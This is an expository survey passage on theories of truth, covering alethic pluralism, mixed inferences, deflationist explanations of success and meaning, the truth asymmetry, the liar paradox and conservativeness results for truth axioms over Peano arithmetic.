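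### One kind of truth or several

Pluralists propose that moral truths may consist in something like coherence, while truths about the weather correspond to facts. Crispin Wright developed the idea in his 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity*. He holds that there is a single concept of truth, described by a list of platitudes. These include the equivalence schema and the principle that a claim may be true without being justified, or justified without being true. Different properties may satisfy the platitudes in different subjects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright tests a property by substituting it for truth in each platitude and checking that the results still hold.

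Being justified fails the test, since no claim can be justified without being justified. Wright instead proposes *superassertibility*, which a claim has if we have or could get a justification for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. A claim can be superassertible before anyone has looked into it, so superassertibility passes the test. Whether it also satisfies the equivalence schema depends on the subject. It may have rained on a certain field ten thousand years ago although no evidence of it remains, in which case "It rained" would be true but not superassertible. But it is hard to believe that an act could be wrong if no amount of reflection would ever give anyone a lasting reason to think so. If that can't happen, moral truth could consist in superassertibility.

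In *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, Wright (2001) separates what deflationists say about the equivalence schema from their dismissal of debates about truth's nature. As a pluralist, he takes those debates seriously. In *A Plurality of Pluralisms*, Wright (2013) denies that philosophers simply blundered in looking for an analysis of truth in general.

Lynch thinks that all truths share one property, and that correspondence and superassertibility *manifest* it, somewhat as red and blue are ways of being coloured. Douglas Edwards compares truth with winning. A chess player wins by checkmate and a football team wins by scoring more goals, but both are winners in the same sense.

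Pluralists have to sort claims by subject, which is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) gives the example "Causing pain is bad", which has physical, mental and moral elements. We could sort by predicate, so that "is bad" makes this a moral claim, but it is less clear where "Knowledge requires true belief" belongs. Pluralism itself is a claim about every subject at once, so its defenders must also explain in what way it is true. Cory Wright (not the Crispin Wright discussed above) has raised a related worry about definitions like Lynch's. To define truth by a list of platitudes, we must first decide that the platitudes are true, which seems to require knowing what truth is. Lynch answers that nearly every attempt to define truth by such a list has this problem.

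Deflationists doubt that the platitudes about truth require anything more than a deflationary account. One platitude is that to assert something is to present it as true. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge think that "true" only helps us to generalise here. To assert that snow is white is to present the world as one in which snow is white, and the same goes for anything else we assert.

Quine and Mark Sainsbury raise a more basic doubt about pluralism. "This tree is an oak" and "Burning live cats is cruel" obviously differ, but the difference between trees and cruelty seems to explain this without two kinds of truth. Similarly, a footballer can score from a corner or off a defender's foot, but these are not two kinds of scoring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pluralists have not yet answered this objection adequately. This gap is serious because the failure of correspondence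 or coherence in some subject supports pluralism only if truth has a nature in every subject.

### Arguments that mix subjects

Christine Tappolet raised a different problem in 1997, about arguments like this one:

1. Setting fire to cats is wrong.
2. Ben set fire to a cat.
3. So Ben did something wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. On the usual definition, this means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But suppose that moral truth is superassertibility and physical truth is correspondence. Line 1 is true in one way and line 2 in another, and it is unclear what kind of truth the argument preserves. According to Cotnoir (2013), in *Validity for Strong Pluralists*, Tappolet offers pluralists three options. They can deny that the argument is valid, accept a kind of truth that all three lines share, or change the definition of validity. Hardly anyone would deny that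 it is valid. If there is a shared kind of truth, Tappolet asks why it isn't "the only one we need".

Lynch accepts that all truths share one kind of truth, but he can reply that we still need the other kinds to explain how particular claims come to have it, as we need the rules of chess to explain why checkmate wins. *Strong* pluralists deny that all truths share a property, so they have to explain validity differently. JC Beall borrows from logics with more than two truth values, counting several values as "designated", meaning roughly that they are ways of being true. A valid argument then has a designated conclusion whenever its premises are designated. Tappolet answers that being designated looks like a general kind of truth under another name. Nikolaj Pedersen suggests that in a valid argument, if each premise has one of the truth properties, the conclusion must have one of them too.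 Cotnoir worries that having "one of the truth properties" may also amount to a general property.

Cotnoir's own solution gives each sentence a row of 1s and 0s, with one place for each subject. With two subjects, a simple physical truth gets ⟨1, 0⟩, a simple moral truth gets ⟨0, 1⟩, and a simple falsehood gets ⟨0, 0⟩. The ordinary rules for "not", "and" and "or" apply to each place separately. An argument is valid if, whatever values we give its simplest sentences, the conclusion has a 1 wherever all the premises do. This covers the argument about Ben if we rewrite line 1 as "If Ben set fire to a cat, he did something wrong", because the conclusion then has a 1 wherever lines 1 and 2 both do. The valid arguments are exactly those of ordinary propositional logic. Since a 1 stands for a different property in each place, no single property has to pass from premises to conclusion.

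A drawback is that some truths get strange values. "Ben set fire to a cat and did something wrong" combines a claim valued ⟨1, 0⟩ with one valued ⟨0, 1⟩. Since the two pairs don't share a 1 in either position, the whole sentence gets ⟨0, 0⟩, the same value as a simple falsehood. Cotnoir treats mixed conjunctions as a separate problem, but people use them as often as mixed arguments.

Strong pluralists have trouble even with arguments that stick to one subject. Strollo (2024), in *Strong Alethic Pluralism and the Fragmentation of Logical Validity*, compares two valid arguments, each about a different subject. If validity is the preservation of truth, and truth is a different property in each subject, the two arguments are valid in different senses, even if they have the same form. Logicians who study validity would then be studying a collection of unrelated properties.

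A deflationist has a simpler answer. The argument about Ben is valid because, necessarily, if setting fire to cats is wrong and Ben set fire to a cat, then Ben did something wrong, and the same holds for any argument of that form. This explanation doesn't use the word "true", which we need only to talk about all valid arguments at once, just as we need it to say that everything Smith says is true. So we needn't look for a property that the premises pass on to the conclusion. But the deflationist assumes that moral sentences make sense after "if", which is what Geach asked noncognitivists to explain.

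In *A quasi-deflationary solution to the problems of mixed inferences and mixed compounds*, Zhang (2024) advises strong pluralists to adopt this answer. They would treat "true" in the definition of validity as a device for generalising, accept that mixed conjunctions are true only in a deflationary sense, and keep a substantive kind of truth for each subject. Zhang recognises that a typical strong pluralist would think this concedes too much. If the deflationist's "true" is enough for logic, pluralists need some other reason to believe that moral truth has a nature of its own.

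## Whether truth explains success or sets a standard

Deflationists say we can explain why the argument about Ben is valid without appealing to a property of truth. They need similar explanations for other cases in which truth seems to matter. For example, people often get what they want because their beliefs are true, and we fault speakers who say something untrue even if they had good reason to say it. If we can't explain such cases without appealing to a property of truth, that property presumably has a nature after all.

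### How Mary got to the party

Mary wants to go to a party and believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. In this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she will probably get there if her belief is true, and probably won't if the party is really at 1001 Southside Avenue. When she arrives, it is natural to say that she got there because her belief was true. A deflationist can explain her arrival without that word:

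- Mary got to the party because she believed that it was at 1001 Northside Avenue, and it was at 1001 Northside Avenue.

Her belief explains why she went to that address, and the location of the party explains why going there worked. Nothing seems to be missing from this explanation. As with the forecast and the failed picnic, we need the word "true" only if we don't know what the belief was.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1978 that truth helps explain why people succeed in general. His first premise was that people tend to reach their goals if their beliefs about how to reach them are true. His second was that many of these beliefs are true, and he concluded that people tend to reach certain kinds of goals. The first premise looks like a law of nature, since it covers beliefs that nobody has ever held and implies what would have happened if someone had believed something else.

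The deflationist replies that Putnam's premise summarizes an endless conjunction of claims, each connecting a belief, a place and an outcome. If Mary believes that the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue, and it is there, she will get what she wants; if she believes that it is at 1001 Southside Avenue, and it is there, she will get what she wants; and so on for every other address. None of these claims mentions truth, but the equivalence schema lets us compress them into one sentence, "If what Mary believes is true, she will get what she wants."

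Nic Damnjanovic questioned this reply in 2005. The generalisation that metal objects conduct electricity is normally enough to show that being metal explains why something conducts, and it is not obvious why being true should be different. Deflationists who deny that there is a property of truth can say that "true" only looks like "metal" in such sentences. Others can accept that truth explains success but deny that this makes it substantive, since on some accounts of explanation a property can explain things without having an underlying nature. The usual reply is that "metal" stands for something that explains every case, whereas "true" only collects the cases together. The deflationist has to show this, and whether they can depends on whether the long conjunction leaves anything out.

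### Patterns and luck

Philip Kitcher thinks that explaining successes one at a time leaves out patterns of success. Suppose Mary has a good map of the city and uses it to find the party, the station and her dentist. We can explain each journey by where she believes the place is and where it actually is, but Kitcher wants to know why her journeys as a group go well. In *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, Wrenn agrees that this needs explaining. He points out that explaining why each man in a population is male and why each woman is female would not explain the ratio of men to women.

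Horwich answers that people infer their beliefs about how to achieve things from other beliefs, and that such inferences tend to lead from truths to truths. For example, Mary believes that the station is across the river and infers that crossing the bridge will get her there. Wrenn objects that even if true premises usually lead to true conclusions, false premises might do so just as often, in which case the truth of Mary's beliefs about the city would not explain her success. Some of her beliefs may also guide her steps directly, without any inference about how to get there.

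But Wrenn denies that a correspondence theory does better. He argues against the theory that combines Tarski's definition of truth with a causal account of reference. On that theory, the truth of Mary's belief depends partly on how her thought of Northside Avenue came to refer to that street, whereas her success depends only on what the belief makes her do now. Suppose that a freak accident creates an exact duplicate of Mary just before she sets off. The duplicate's thoughts have no history, so on this theory they refer to nothing and her beliefs are not true, yet she walks to the same house and finds the same party. Wrenn sets aside theories that explain reference by what helps people to act successfully, because they explain truth by success and so cannot explain success by truth.

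Will Gamester (2018), in *Truth: explanation, success, and coincidence*, argues that deflationists can't distinguish Mary's kind of success from luck. He imagines a game show in which the host puts a cheque for a million pounds into box X and the contestant wins by choosing the right box:

- Alison believes that the cheque is in box X. She chooses box X and wins.
- Bryan believes the same, but someone has secretly moved the cheque to box Y. He chooses box X and wins nothing.
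- Callum is in the same position as Bryan, but an eccentric billionaire in the audience loves box X. She is so pleased with his choice that she gives him a million pounds.

The deflationist explains Alison's success by saying that she chose box X because she wanted a million pounds and believed that choosing box X would get it for her, and that doing so got her the money. The same explanation applies to Callum, even though his success was a coincidence and hers was not.

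Gamester compares this with the fact that the sun and the moon look about the same size from the earth. If that is a coincidence, we can only explain separately how big each of them looks. If it is not a coincidence, two separate explanations miss the real one. He thinks an inflationist can easily supply what is missing in Alison's case by saying that she succeeded because her beliefs were true. Callum's belief that the cheque was in box X, by contrast, was false. A deflationist can point to the same difference, but Gamester asks why, if truth explains nothing, that difference should matter to whether a success is a coincidence.

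Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, concedes that Horwich's conjunction is too weak, because it gives a different reason for each success. Suppose Mary got to the party, and Bill nodded to the bartender and got a beer. We want to say that both succeeded for the same reason, namely that they acted on true beliefs. Wrenn compares this to explaining why a force of 2 newtons accelerates a 4-kilogram ball at 0.5 metres per second squared. We could cite a rule that covers only 4-kilogram balls, but the law that force equals mass times acceleration also explains why the same force would accelerate an 8-kilogram ball half as much.

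He therefore looks for a general law, and finds one about belief rather than truth:

1. For any p, someone's belief that p disposes that person to act as if p.
2. To act as if p is to do things that would ordinarily succeed if p, and would not ordinarily succeed otherwise.
3. So, for any p, if someone acts on the belief that p, and p, the action will ordinarily succeed.

Line 3 expresses the connection between true belief and success without the word "true". Line 1 is part of what it is to have a belief. A state that did not dispose Mary to head for Northside Avenue when she wanted to find the party would hardly be the belief that the party was there. Since the law holds for any p, it covers all of Mary's journeys. It also covers beliefs she might have had instead, which answers Michael Lynch's complaint that deflationists can't say whether she would still have succeeded with a different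 true belief.

Not every deflationist can use the law. "For any p" generalises over whole sentences, which Horwich thinks we can do only by using the concept of truth. Wrenn treats this kind of generality as basic and says we learn to understand it by using it. He accepts that "true" may be indispensable to speakers who have no other way of expressing such laws, but denies that an indispensable word must stand for a substantive property.

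Callum's case is also a bigger problem than Wrenn allows. Wrenn says that Callum's kind of success falls outside the law because no law connects false beliefs with success. But Gamester notes that Callum also believed that choosing box X would bring him a million pounds, and that this belief was true, though only by luck. Line 3 covers it. To separate Callum from Alison, we have to apply the law to their shared belief that the cheque was in box X. Both acted as if it was there. For Alison it was, so the law explains her success, but for Callum it wasn't, so something else had to make his action succeed. An inflationist has to pick out the same belief, because Callum's lucky belief is true on any reasonable theory of truth. The two contestants therefore differ in where the cheque was and how they reasoned about it, and a substantive property of truth adds nothing to this.

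### One equation, two unknowns

Wrenn's law is about the belief *that p*, so it assumes that beliefs have contents. Many philosophers explain the contents of beliefs and the meanings of sentences through truth. On their view, to know what a sentence means is to know the condition under which it is true. Donald Davidson proposed in 1967 that a theory like Tarski's could serve as a theory of meaning. If the theory implies that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, it gives the meaning of the German sentence. Similarly, linguists often treat the content of a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it would be true.

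Michael Dummett argued in 1959 that T-sentences cannot explain both meaning and truth. We can learn what a sentence means from its T-sentence only if we already know what "true" means, and we can learn about "true" from it only if we already know what the sentence means. Consider "Tachyons can travel back in time", where tachyons are hypothetical particles that move faster than light. If understanding this sentence consists in knowing when it is true, we need the concept of truth before we can understand it, so we can't learn that concept from its T-sentence. Horwich sums up the objection as having "a single equation and two unknowns". With the equation x + y = 10, for example, we can work out one number only if we already know the other.

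Deflationists who use T-sentences to explain "true" can avoid the circle by explaining meaning without truth conditions. Horwich holds that a word gets its meaning from basic regularities in how people use it, such as their readiness to call something "red" when they see that it is red. Robert Brandom explains meaning by inference. Someone who understands "This is red" can infer, for instance, that the thing is coloured. Hartry Field combines the role a sentence plays in a person's thinking with what it indicates about the world. For example, people tend to accept "It is raining" when it is raining nearby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all three accounts still need a lot of work, and Michael Devitt rejects them all in favour of truth conditions.

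Other philosophers doubt that deflationists have to give up truth conditions. Michael Williams argued in 1999 that "true" only helps us to generalise, even in a theory of meaning for a particular language. The rule for "oder" in the German fragment, for example, sums up what endlessly many German sentences mean, such as that snow is white or coal is white, or that coal is white or snow is not white. Claire Horisk accepts that there is a circle but thinks it is harmless if we want to show how meaning and truth are connected without reducing either to the other.

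These replies work for a theory that pairs sentences with what they say, but such a theory does not explain why Germans' use of "Schnee" connects it with snow rather than coal, a question Field raised about Tarski's theory. The answer may mention truth. Davidson, for instance, thought we have to interpret people so that most of their basic beliefs come out true. But "Most of her beliefs are true" can again be a summary: she believes that it is raining and it is raining, she believes that the street is wet and it is wet, and so on for most of what she believes. A deflationist would be in difficulty only if explaining meaning required a property of truth that such summaries could not replace.

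### "Because"

Even if truth explains nothing, something seems to explain truth. Aristotle observed in the *Categories* that if a man exists, the statement that he exists is true, and if the statement is true, he exists. Yet the man's existence is somehow the cause of the statement's truth, and not the other way round. The same holds of snow:

- The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white. (right)
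- Snow is white because the proposition that snow is white is true. (wrong)

On a correspondence theory this is just what we should expect, since the proposition is true by being related to the snow. For a deflationist who thinks that the instances of the equivalence schema hold necessarily, it appears to lead to an absurd result:

1. The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white.
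2. Necessarily, snow is white if and only if the proposition that snow is white is true.
3. So snow is white because snow is white.

The step to line 3 uses line 2 to replace "the proposition that snow is white is true" with "snow is white". Line 3 is false, because nothing explains itself. Switching from the proposition to the sentence "Snow is white" doesn't help a deflationist who thinks the T-sentence for that sentence is also necessary, because the same replacement is then possible.

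The usual reply is that the replacement isn't valid in a "because" sentence. Sets provide an example that doesn't involve truth. The set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates exists, and necessarily, the set exists if and only if he does. If we could swap these two claims, we would have to conclude that Socrates exists because Socrates exists. So even necessarily equivalent claims can't always be swapped in a "because" sentence.

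Horwich can use this reply because he says only that the two sides of an instance are necessarily equivalent. Ramsey held that they mean the same, which seems to leave no difference between line 1 and line 3. But "because" may distinguish even between expressions that we ordinarily define in terms of each other. "Ruby is a vixen because she is a female fox" sounds like a good explanation, although a vixen just is a female fox. Schnieder (2010) discusses a puzzle of this kind that arises from combining plausible claims about "because" with a standard view of conceptual analysis.

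Blocking the replacement prevents the absurd conclusion, but it doesn't explain why the proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white, and not the reverse. Horwich points to the order in which we explain things. We first try to deduce why snow is white from the laws of physics and the way the universe began, and then use the equivalence schema to deduce that the proposition is true. But the schema also lets us deduce that snow is white from the truth of the proposition, so deduction alone can't settle which fact explains the other. Similarly, we can calculate the height of a flagpole from its shadow, although the shadow doesn't explain the height.

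Benjamin Schnieder and others have suggested that the asymmetry comes from our concepts. On one version of this idea, we explain the claim that needs more concepts by the one that needs fewer, as we explain Ruby's being a vixen by her being a female fox. A child can think that Rex is barking without having the concept of a proposition or of truth, but nobody can think that the proposition that Rex is barking is true without being able to think that Rex is barking. This explanation suits deflationists because it appeals to the concept of truth and not to a hidden nature. In a 2025 paper, Schnieder credits Aristotle with the insight that a proposition is true because things are as it represents them.

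David Liggins, in *Deflationism, Conceptual Explanation, and the Truth Asymmetry* (2016), raises two objections to the conceptual proposal, both in itself and as an option for deflationists. Dodd (2018), in *A minimalist explanation of Truth's asymmetry*, replies that a minimalist can explain the asymmetry conceptually. Caputo, in *The Dependence of Truth on Being*, also argues that minimalism is consistent with truth's depending on how things are. But the dependence seems older than our concepts. The proposition that the earth has a moon was presumably true because the earth had a moon, long before anyone could think about either. The deflationist has to reply that we are using our present concepts to describe that earlier time, as we do when we say that some animal was a vixen because it was a female fox.

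*Deflationism, explanation and because* (2025) goes further by proposing to replace the instances of the schema with principles that contain "because". It uses the logic of "because" to answer Gamester's objection, but finds that deflationists can't fully resolve a remaining concern with that logic alone. The paper calls its view "Aristotelian Deflationism" and acknowledges that it isn't deflationist in the strictest sense. A deflationist who adopts it no longer holds that the schema covers everything there is to say about truth, though the new principles still don't specify what truth consists in.

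### Playing to win

In 1959, Dummett raised another objection by comparing truth to winning a game. We could tell a stranger which final positions in chess count as wins for White and which as wins for Black. The stranger could then sort positions correctly without knowing that players *try* to win. Dummett thought this explanation would leave out part of the concept of winning. Similarly, the T-sentences specify when each statement counts as true but leave out that people aim to make true statements.

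In chess, "checkmate" describes a position, and its definition does not mention what anyone wants. If players tried to get their own kings checkmated, the word would describe the same positions, but the player who delivered checkmate would lose. Dummett thinks that "true" is like "win", which names what players aim at. A deflationist can answer that "true" is like "checkmate", and that the aim of speaking truly belongs to an account of assertion. This answer has some support, because what people aim at in speaking helps to fix what their sentences mean, and the schema then gives the conditions under which those sentences are true. If everyone in a community tried to say "It is raining" only when it was dry, we would soon suspect that their sentence meant that it was dry.

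Deflationists can also state the aim without "true" in any particular case. Suppose Mary tells Jack that the party is on Northside Avenue. She has seen the invitation, but the hosts have since moved the party. She had good grounds for what she said, and there was still something wrong with it:

- If someone says that the party is on Northside Avenue when it isn't, what they say is open to criticism.

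The same goes for snow, prime numbers and everything else people make statements about, and "true" lets us cover them all in one sentence. The norm that we should say only what is true is then no more evidence of a property of truth than Mary's success was.

Crispin Wright argued in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) that this concedes more than deflationists can afford. Deflationists accept the equivalence schema, and he used it to show that truth is a different standard from warrant, that is, from having good enough grounds to assert something. Take the statement that Jack is at the party:

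1. If "Jack is at the party" is not true, then Jack is not at the party. (from the schema)
2. If Jack is not at the party, then "Jack is not at the party" is true. (from the schema for the negative sentence)
3. So if "Jack is at the party" is not true, "Jack is not at the party" is true.

Warrant differs from truth in this respect. If Mary has heard nothing about Jack's plans, she has no warrant to say that he is at the party, but that doesn't give her warrant to say that he isn't. So a statement can meet one standard without meeting the other, and "true" marks a separate standard. Wright concluded that deflationism is unstable, because it holds that "true" attributes no substantial characteristic.

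Ian Rumfitt replied in 1995 that Wright had left out denial. People can have grounds for denying a statement as well as for asserting one. If "is not true" is a way of rejecting a statement, Mary may apply it only when she has grounds for denial. She has heard nothing about Jack, so she can't say that "Jack is at the party" is not true or that he isn't there. "Not true" and "not" therefore apply in the same cases, as line 3 requires, without any standard beyond being justified in asserting or denying something. This blocks Wright's argument, but it hardly explains the case of the invitation. Mary was justified in saying that the party was on Northside Avenue, but we still think she got something wrong.

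Field accepts that there is a further standard but denies that it is a problem. He sees no difficulty in wanting all one's beliefs to be true in the disquotational sense, or in a general practice of badgering others to want the same. Someone with this desire wants to believe that the party is on Northside Avenue only if it is, to believe that seven is prime only if it is, and so on. Horwich similarly answers that Wright shows only that we can use "true" to express a norm, and that when we do, we are again using it to generalise.

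Armour-Garb and Woodbridge can keep the norm general, rather than letting it become an endless list, by reading "for all p" as "however things are". We also have a simple reason to care about each instance of the norm, because we act on our beliefs and, by Wrenn's law, an action based on the belief that p ordinarily succeeds only if p. That explains why we want our own beliefs and what others tell us to be true, though perhaps not why we would want the truth about a distant galaxy.

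Huw Price developed a different argument from norms in papers of 1998 and 2003. He imagined speakers who merely voice opinions. They criticise one another for insincerity and for holding opinions without adequate grounds, but never simply for being wrong. Suppose Ann says the party is on Northside Avenue and Bob says it is on Southside Avenue. If both are sincere and have some evidence, these speakers see nothing to settle, much as we see nothing to settle when two diners order different dishes. We, by contrast, would think that Ann or Bob must be mistaken, even before we knew which, and this gives them a reason to compare their evidence. Price called truth a "convenient friction" because it makes differences of opinion matter and so keeps people arguing until they resolve them.

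Price's speakers could have a word that obeys the equivalence schema. They could say "That's true" to express the same opinion as someone who has just spoken, and "Everything Smith says is true" to endorse all of Smith's opinions at once. If so, a word can do everything that deflationists say "true" is for and still lack something that matters to our use of it. Price objects to the claim that the concept of truth serves only to generalise. He does not conclude that truth is correspondence or any other property with a nature.

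Deflationists can agree that the schema doesn't supply the missing norm. Price's speakers lack the practice of faulting someone who says that the party is on Southside Avenue when it isn't, and we can describe that practice without the word "true". We don't seem to need the word to take part in it either. A small child who shouts "No, it isn't!" at her brother may not yet have learned to call anything true, but she is already treating him as wrong rather than just as having a different opinion.

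## Whether the schema proves the general laws of truth

Deflationists explain success, validity and the norm of speaking truly by treating "true" as a device for generalising. Their theory should then be able to prove the generalisations about truth that nearly everyone accepts, such as these:

- Every sentence of the form "If p, then p" is true.
- A conjunction (an "and" sentence) is true if and only if both its parts are true.
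- For every sentence, either it or its negation is true.

The T-sentences let us prove any particular case, such as that "If snow is white, then snow is white" is true, but not the general laws. Tarski rejected a theory made up only of T-sentences because it "would lack the most important and most fruitful general theorems" (quoted in Halbach 2015, *Classical compositional truth*). In 1993 Anil Gupta used this point to argue against deflationism, and philosophers now call it the *generalisation problem*.

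The T-sentences fall short because proofs are finite. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, whatever follows from infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them. Suppose someone claims to prove the first law from just two T-sentences, the ones for "Snow is white" and "Seven is prime". We can reread "x is true" throughout the proof as follows:

- x is "Snow is white" and snow is white, or x is "Seven is prime" and seven is prime.

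Both T-sentences still hold on this reading. But "If coal is black, then coal is black" is not on the list, so it does not count as "true", and the general law is false. A valid proof can't lead from premises that hold to a conclusion that doesn't, so the two T-sentences do not imply the law. A proof that used more T-sentences would need a longer list, but every such list leaves some sentences out. Heck calls this kind of definition "list-like" in *The Logical Strength of Compositional Principles*.

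Gupta and Christopher Hill stress that anyone who understands "true" and "if" can know the first law without investigating anything. If the schema is all there is to the concept of truth, it should explain how this knowledge is possible. As it stands, the schema lets us move from a generalisation to its particular cases, but not from the cases to the generalisation.

### From "each" to "all"

Deflationists who accept the single formula with "for some p" can derive the general laws from it, because it is already general. Horwich rejects that formula and instead adds a premise about reasoning. Anyone who proves that a particular proposition of the form "If p, then p" is true can see that the same proof would work for any other. Horwich thinks that people who see this are justified in concluding that all such propositions are true. We reason in the same way about numbers and triangles, so his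 extra premise isn't specifically about truth. He can therefore still say that the schema is the only part of the explanation that is specifically about truth.

However, the thought that we could prove any such proposition true is itself general, and it doesn't imply that they are all true. To conclude that they are, we must also assume that whatever we could prove is true, which looks like another general law of truth. Horwich can answer that people trust their proofs without first proving that proofs are trustworthy. This plausibly explains why we accept the law, but it doesn't show that the law follows from the schema.

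Field proposes that we reason with the letter "p" itself, not just with the sentences we can put in its place:

1. "If p, then p" is true if and only if, if p, then p. (from the schema)
2. If p, then p. (from logic)
3. So "If p, then p" is true.
4. So every sentence of the form "If p, then p" is true.

In line 3 the letter occurs only inside quotation marks. Field adds a rule that lets us replace such a letter with a generalisation about all sentences, which gives line 4.

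The weakness of this proof is that it depends on the new rule, which someone could reject without contradiction while accepting every T-sentence. Volker Halbach showed in 2001 that the T-sentences for arithmetic yield the general laws for "not", "and" and "all" if a further principle is added, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) reports. The T-sentences must be in a version that also covers formulas with variables, and the added principle is that whatever the theory built on them proves of each number holds of every number. So a deflationist has to accept the T-sentences and also trust what they prove. Heck, in *Disquotationalism and the Compositional Principles*, objects further that deflationist proofs of a law like the one about conjunctions fail to capture its whole content.

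### The liar

The schema also proves too much. In ordinary logic, we can derive a contradiction from the T-sentence for the liar sentence L, which is "L is not true":

1. L is true if and only if L is not true. (the T-sentence for L)
2. Suppose L is true. Then, by line 1, L is not true, which contradicts the supposition. So L is not true.
3. Since L is not true, line 1 implies that L is true.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other. Forbidding sentences that contain their own names wouldn't help, because Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers lets us construct a sentence that works like L in any language with arithmetic and a word for truth.

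Horwich keeps ordinary logic and drops the T-sentence for L. Field keeps the schema and gives up the law of excluded middle, so he need not accept that L is either true or not true. JC Beall and Bradley Armour-Garb have argued that deflationists should accept that L is both true and not true, and adopt a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge instead treat L as meaningless.

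If we restrict the schema, it is natural to drop only the instances that cause contradictions. In 1992 Vann McGee showed that this policy does not settle which instances to keep. Let K be the sentence "K is true if and only if the number of stars is even". Its T-sentence is:

- K is true if and only if (K is true if and only if the number of stars is even).

If K is true, the part in brackets holds, so the number of stars is even. If K is not true, the part in brackets fails, and since K is not true, it can fail only if the number of stars is even. So the T-sentence for K implies that the number of stars is even. Replacing "even" with "odd" gives a sentence whose T-sentence implies that the number is odd. Each T-sentence is consistent on its own, but we can't keep both, and nothing about truth determines which to drop. McGee proved that there are uncountably many ways to keep as many T-sentences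 as consistency with arithmetic allows, and many of the resulting theories prove false statements about numbers. Horwich aims to exclude as few instances as possible, so he needs a further principle to determine which ones.

The strictest restriction allows T-sentences only for sentences that do not contain "true". These are called *typed* T-sentences. This restriction avoids the liar but also excludes harmless sentences such as "'Snow is white' is true". A looser restriction admits *positive* sentences, in which "true" occurs only within an even number of negations. It still excludes L, and it also excludes K because "if and only if" contains a hidden negation.

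### Conservative extensions

The obvious remedy for the generalisation problem is to add the general laws as axioms. According to an argument that Leon Horsten published in 1995, and that Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland developed in 1998 and 1999, deflationists can't afford to do this. Take a *base theory* B that doesn't contain the word "true", and add some axioms for truth. The enlarged theory is a *conservative extension* of B if and only if it meets this condition:

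- For every sentence S that does not contain "true", if B and the truth axioms together prove S, then B alone proves S.

(The formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deflationism mistakenly has the letter for the base theory's language where it needs the letter for the theory.)

The argument is that if truth has no nature and explains nothing, axioms about truth should not prove anything new about numbers or planets. Shapiro asked how thin the notion of arithmetical truth could be if we learn more about the numbers by using it. But people who accept a theory should also be able to conclude that all of its theorems are true. Ketland (2013) explains in *Reflective Adequacy and Conservativeness* that a theory of truth strong enough to prove this for arithmetic also proves that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic alone can't do.

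The standard test case is Peano arithmetic, which has a few axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and infinitely many induction axioms. For each property the language can express, an induction axiom states that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. When we add the word "true", we must decide whether to add induction axioms for properties we can express only with that word.

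Typed T-sentences are conservative over Peano arithmetic even if we add all the new induction axioms. The reason is the same as for the generalisation problem. Any proof uses finitely many T-sentences, so we can replace "true" throughout with a list-like definition. The T-sentences in the proof then become theorems of Peano arithmetic, and the new induction axioms become ordinary ones. If the conclusion doesn't contain "true", the replacement leaves it unchanged, so Peano arithmetic could already prove it. (The T-sentences are not conservative over pure logic. They imply that "0 = 0" is true and its negation is not, so there must be at least two things, whereas logic guarantees only one.)

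*Compositional* axioms turn Tarski's recursive clauses for words like "not", "and" and "or" into laws about all sentences of arithmetic. By another of these axioms, a sentence beginning "For every number" is true if and only if all its instances are. The compositional axioms are also conservative over Peano arithmetic, as long as we add no induction axioms containing "true". Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan established nearly this result in 1981 by studying the structures that fit the axioms. Leigh's *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) proved it by showing how to rewrite derivations so that the steps involving "true" disappear.

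With both the compositional axioms and the new induction axioms, we can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent:

1. Every axiom of Peano arithmetic is true.
2. The rules of inference lead from truths only to truths.
3. Call a proof *good* if all its lines are true. A proof with no lines is trivially good. If all proofs with n lines are good, so are all proofs with n + 1 lines, because the last line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rules. By induction, all proofs are good.
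4. So every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true.
5. "0 = 1" is not true, so it is not a theorem.
6. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Line 3 applies induction to the property a number n has when all proofs with n lines are good. We need "true" to express this property. But the conclusion, Con, is an arithmetical sentence that does not contain "true", and Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove it.

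| Truth axioms added to Peano arithmetic | Without induction for "true" | With induction for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Typed T-sentences | Conservative | Conservative |
| Compositional axioms for arithmetic | Conservative | Proves Con |
| Positive T-sentences (for formulas with variables too) | Conservative | Proves Con and much more |

### The Tarski boundary

Logicians have studied which laws of truth we can add to the compositional axioms without the theory proving new theorems about numbers. They call the dividing line the *Tarski boundary*, and Wcisło and Łełyk survey results about it in *Strong and Weak Truth Principles*.

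Line 1 of the consistency proof does not by itself make the theory non-conservative. Without the new induction axioms, the compositional axioms prove each axiom of Peano arithmetic true, but they don't prove the general statement that all of them are true. We can add that every induction axiom of Peano arithmetic is true, and the resulting theory is still conservative by a theorem in *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025). This theory makes some proofs about numbers enormously shorter, so a notion of truth can be very useful in arithmetic even if it doesn't let us prove anything new there. In 2025 Bartosz Wcisło showed that the theory remains conservative even if we add another principle, called collection, for formulas containing "true". Collection states that if every number below some limit is related in a certain way to at least one number, then there is a second limit such that each of them is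 related in that way to a number below it.

Other laws that sound harmless do make a theory of truth non-conservative. One is that every logical truth is true. Together with the compositional axioms, it implies that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This is awkward for anyone who wants a conservative theory, since it is hard to think of a less controversial law of truth. A weaker law is that every sentence is true if it is valid just because of how it uses words like "if", "and" and "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as revised in November 2025, reports that nobody yet knows whether this law also makes the theory non-conservative.

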